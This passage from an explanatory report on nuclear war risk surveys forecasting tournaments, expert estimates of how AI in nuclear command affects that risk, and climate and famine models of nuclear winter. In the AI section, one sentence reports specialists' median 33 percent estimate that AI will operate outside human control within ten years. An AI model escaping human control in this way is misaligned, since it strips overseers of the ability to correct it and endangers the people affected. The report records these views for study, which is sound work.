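Survivors may also underestimate the risk because people can look back only on a history that left someone alive to do so, as *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, points out. Suppose a person initially thought the annual risk of nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent. Ordinarily, 80 years without nuclear war should reduce their confidence in the higher figure from 50 to 18 percent. But if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, survivors would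 see 80 years without one whichever figure was true. By the reasoning in *Anthropic Shadow*, the record would then be no evidence, and the person's confidence should stay at 50 percent.

A war that would have left half as many people alive today is an intermediate case, and confidence in the higher figure falls to about 26 percent. Some philosophers reject this correction, arguing that survivors are more likely to exist if the risk is low, so their existence is evidence of safety. The dispute matters most for extinction. Most nuclear wars would leave many survivors, so the peaceful record is still some evidence that such wars are unlikely.

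### What forecasters estimate

Forecasters can combine all this evidence with their knowledge of current politics. Researchers often compare specialists with "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams and tried to persuade one another before giving final answers. For the main nuclear question, they estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

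Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) set a much lower threshold in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. They asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years.

| Outcome | Superforecasters (median) | Nuclear experts (median) | Public (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event kills over 1,000 people by 2030 (2022 tournament) | 4% | 4.5% | 7% |
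| Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2050 (2022 tournament) | 1.8% | 3.4% | 6% |
| Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Over 10 million people die, by 2045 (2024 study) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The tournament had only 13 nuclear experts, and just four of them answered the question in the first row, so the 2024 study is the better guide to specialist opinion. Its median expert forecast is equivalent to about 0.24 percent a year, and its median superforecaster forecast to about 0.05 percent.

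Experts disagreed widely around these medians. In 2024, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. Those with higher forecasts stressed current conflicts, new weapons and the decline of arms control, while those with lower ones stressed deterrence and doubted that a war would reach major cities. The spread can be far wider for short-term questions. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon over London. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that their answers ranged from 0.000000005 to 0.02 percent.

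The superforecasters' answers are also inconsistent across the two studies. Killing 10 percent of humanity means killing about 800 million people, eighty times the 2024 threshold, so it should be much less likely. Yet the 2022 group gave it a higher annual probability (about 0.06 percent) than the 2024 group gave the smaller disaster. The timing may explain some of the difference, since the 2022 tournament began within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Even so, the inconsistency is a reason not to make much of the difference between a 1 percent forecast and a 2 percent one.

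It is hard to say whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. Experts know more about the weapons and the governments that hold them, but people who think nuclear war is likely may be more drawn to the field. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year, and Williams and colleagues note that there is little evidence their skill extends to forecasts decades ahead.

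### What a war between great powers would add

Williams and colleagues also asked how the forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. The answers are among the few figures available on the link between war and nuclear catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Experts' probability | Effect on experts' forecast | Superforecasters' probability | Effect on superforecasters' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
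| Fighting between Russia and the US kills over 500 | 5% | × 3.1 | 1.8% | × 2.8 |
| Fighting between China and the US kills over 500 | 10% | × 1.8 | 6% | × 2 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | × 2.3 | 19% | × 1.9 |

A multiplier of 3.1 would raise the experts' 5 percent to about 15 percent. Most of them therefore expected even a shooting war between Russia and the United States to end without 10 million nuclear deaths. They gave such a war a 5 percent chance, so it accounts for only about 0.8 of the original 5 percentage points. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions and covers wars only up to 2030. The multipliers also reflect what the event would reveal about the state of the world, not only what it would cause.

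The median participant would not have changed their forecast if missile submarines had become easier to detect, although the debate about new technology might suggest a larger effect.

### How much AI changes the estimates

Nobody has produced a well-supported figure for how much AI adds to or subtracts from the risk of nuclear war. The closest estimate comes from the 2024 study, in which experts and superforecasters considered a hypothetical policy. Under it, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly develop a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and agree to a moratorium on using high-risk models in those systems. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster by 7 percent. These reductions would lower the experts' overall forecast from 5 percent to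 4 percent and the superforecasters' from 1 percent to 0.93 percent.

These numbers roughly indicate how much danger forecasters saw in the riskiest uses of AI in command systems. They exclude AI in conventional targeting and intelligence, which the moratorium would not cover, and any benefits of AI that states would keep. About a fifth of the experts thought the policy would make no difference, and none thought it would raise the risk.

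Forecasters also have trouble estimating how far AI has entered nuclear command systems, because governments may never disclose it. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked professional forecasters how likely it was that neural networks would be an essential part of American or Chinese nuclear command by 2028 and that this would be publicly known by 2038. The median estimates were 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. One forecaster put the chance of adoption at 70 percent for China and 60 percent for the United States, but gave only a 15 percent chance that China's use would become public, so this forecaster's answer mostly reflected expected secrecy.

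*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey of practitioners, covered 111 American specialists, 87 percent of whom had worked in government. They responded between April and July 2026. Fifty-four percent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 7 percent expected AI to reduce it, and 27 percent were unsure. Among the 42 who answered the nuclear questions, half thought the risks of putting AI into nuclear command outweighed the benefits, while 21 percent took a positive view. They most often named mistaken AI-assisted warnings and automation bias among the top risks.

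Survey respondents also estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Their median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Yet only 26 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with over 10 million deaths by 2050. Many respondents apparently expected a loss of control to be limited or reversible, or used the phrase more loosely than a researcher would.

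These answers are good evidence that people who work on the problem are concerned, but weak evidence of the size of the risk. The organisers recruited through professional networks, so people already worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey, and all the participants were based in the United States.

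*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill over 10 percent of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the figure for catastrophes from any cause was 15 percent. The survey has no separate figure for nuclear war, and a nuclear war that began with an AI error could reasonably count as either a nuclear or an AI-related catastrophe.

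### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Forecasts of how AI will affect nuclear risk depend partly on forecasts of AI itself, which have a poor record. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and AI experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

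Later forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were close on several tests, including a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 percent forecast, 40.7 percent actual), but 20 points too low on a hacking test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked at 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most.

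Because forecasters underestimated AI, the forecasts from 2022 and 2024 may be based on weaker AI than was later developed. This does not necessarily mean they underestimated the risk of nuclear war, since better AI could make warning systems more reliable as well as making attacks faster. The tournament's scores cannot resolve the disagreement between experts and superforecasters, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and participants who did better on short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

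### Deaths from the explosions

A nuclear explosion kills through blast, heat and radiation, and an explosion near the ground also spreads radioactive fallout downwind. The targets affect the death toll as much as the number of weapons. In *Plan A* (2019), researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO that killed about 34 million people and injured another 57 million within hours. More than 90% of these casualties came in the last phase, when each side attacked the other's cities, rather than in the earlier strikes on bases and missile silos.

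A larger attack on cities could directly kill several times as many people, but probably fewer than the 2022 tournament's threshold of 10 percent of humanity. A war would probably have to cause famine as well to reach that threshold.

### Soot, cooling and famine

Burning cities would produce soot. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but the stratosphere has almost no rain, and sunlight there warms the dark particles, which makes them rise higher. Soot there could block sunlight for years, making the ground colder and drier and shortening growing seasons. Scientists call the severe form of this effect nuclear winter.

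Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* how soot from nuclear war would affect people's diets worldwide. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, used the resulting weather to simulate major crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed.

| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
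|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
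| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Crop calories fell by about 7 percent over the first five years in the smallest case and by about 90 percent within three to four years in the largest.

The last column depends on assumptions about how people would respond. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops and that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to survive, about 1,900 calories a day, while the rest get nothing. Real governments might share food less efficiently, which would raise the toll. But farmers might switch to hardier crops and countries might keep trading, which would lower it. In a 2024 study, Morgan Rivers and colleagues estimated that trade and rapid adaptation could prevent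 much of the famine even after the largest war. Both would be difficult if the war had wrecked ports, fuel supplies and governments.

Some of the wars would also be hard to fight with present arsenals. India and Pakistan have a combined total of about 360 warheads, fewer than the 500 assumed, and neither has tested a weapon with a yield close to 100 kilotons. The largest scenario uses more warheads than all nuclear-armed states had deployed in January 2026, although Russia and the United States hold thousands more in storage.

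### The dispute over how high the soot rises

All six scenarios start with soot already high in the atmosphere. The main dispute is whether soot would get there. The amount that would get there depends on how much material burns, how much of that turns into soot, and how much of the soot isn't washed out by rain.

In a 2018 study, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated both the fires and the climate effects of a war between India and Pakistan using 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the model's atmosphere, they got cooling similar to that in earlier studies. But their simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes, and most of it never reached the stratosphere. The cooling was much smaller, and they found no nuclear winter.

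Robock and other critics replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a lightly built suburban area with too little to burn, and had stopped the fire simulation after 40 minutes. Reisner and colleagues answered that adding more fuel did not change their conclusion. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that soot rose much higher from areas with denser fuel. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that smoke plumes need the heat released by condensing water to reach the stratosphere, so a model without moisture would keep the soot too low.

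Real fires provide some evidence for each side. In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and some scientists feared cooling across much of Asia. The smoke stayed low and had little effect beyond the region. In 2017 smoke from Canadian wildfires entered the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it to about 23 kilometres over two months. Neither case closely resembles a city burning all at once, because oil-well fires are small and scattered and wildfire smoke contains relatively little black soot.

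The Los Alamos result is a strong reason to doubt famine estimates for a small war, but a weaker reason to doubt them for a large one. If only a tenth of the 150 million tonnes in the largest scenario reached the stratosphere, that would still be 15 million tonnes, close to the second scenario in the table, in which more than 900 million people have no food. The reduction would have to be much more than tenfold to remove the danger of famine after a full-scale war.

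Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review the question. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), traces the effects from the weapons used through fires, smoke, climate, farming and society. It identifies large gaps in data and models at many of these steps and recommends that research teams compare their models on the same scenarios. The report did not settle how much soot would rise, so neither Xia's death estimates nor the Los Alamos finding of no nuclear winter is an established forecast.

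Uncertainty about soot also affects the probability forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some tournament participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Some participants also suspected that scientists who campaign for arms control had been drawn to the more frightening models, but couldn't tell whether the campaigning or the models came first.

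### Mass death, collapse and extinction

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending civilization, and even the collapse of civilization might not cause human extinction. The evidence is strongest for mass death, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what single weapons do to cities and physicists can calculate the effects of larger ones. Famine could plausibly add to the deaths, but that depends on how much soot the fires would send into the atmosphere.

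Collapse is harder to study, partly because researchers have no agreed definition. It usually means that governments, trade and industry fail across much of the world for a long time. Some historical cases are hopeful. Most European states survived the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but medieval villages grew most of their own food, whereas modern cities need electricity, fuel and fertiliser from far away. Germany and Japan rebuilt within two decades of 1945, but they had help from the United States, a rich country that the war had barely damaged. A war between today's great powers could leave no country able to give such help. Neither forecasting study asked about collapse, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate its probability.

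Extinction is much less likely than either. The 2022 tournament defined it as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive, which would require the death of more than 99.9999 percent of humanity. Even in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, about a billion of 6.7 billion people would still have food after two years. Australia and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, and tournament participants noted that few weapons would land in the Southern Hemisphere or on remote islands.

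The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074 percent, and the median nuclear expert put it at 0.55 percent. The experts' figure is more than seven times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only twice theirs for a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Other estimates over roughly a century range from 0.005 percent to about 1.6 percent. Toby Ord's estimate of 0.1 percent also includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

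No published climate model shows a nuclear war killing everyone. Extinction would probably require something more, such as cold that lasted much longer than the models predict or a pandemic among starving survivors.
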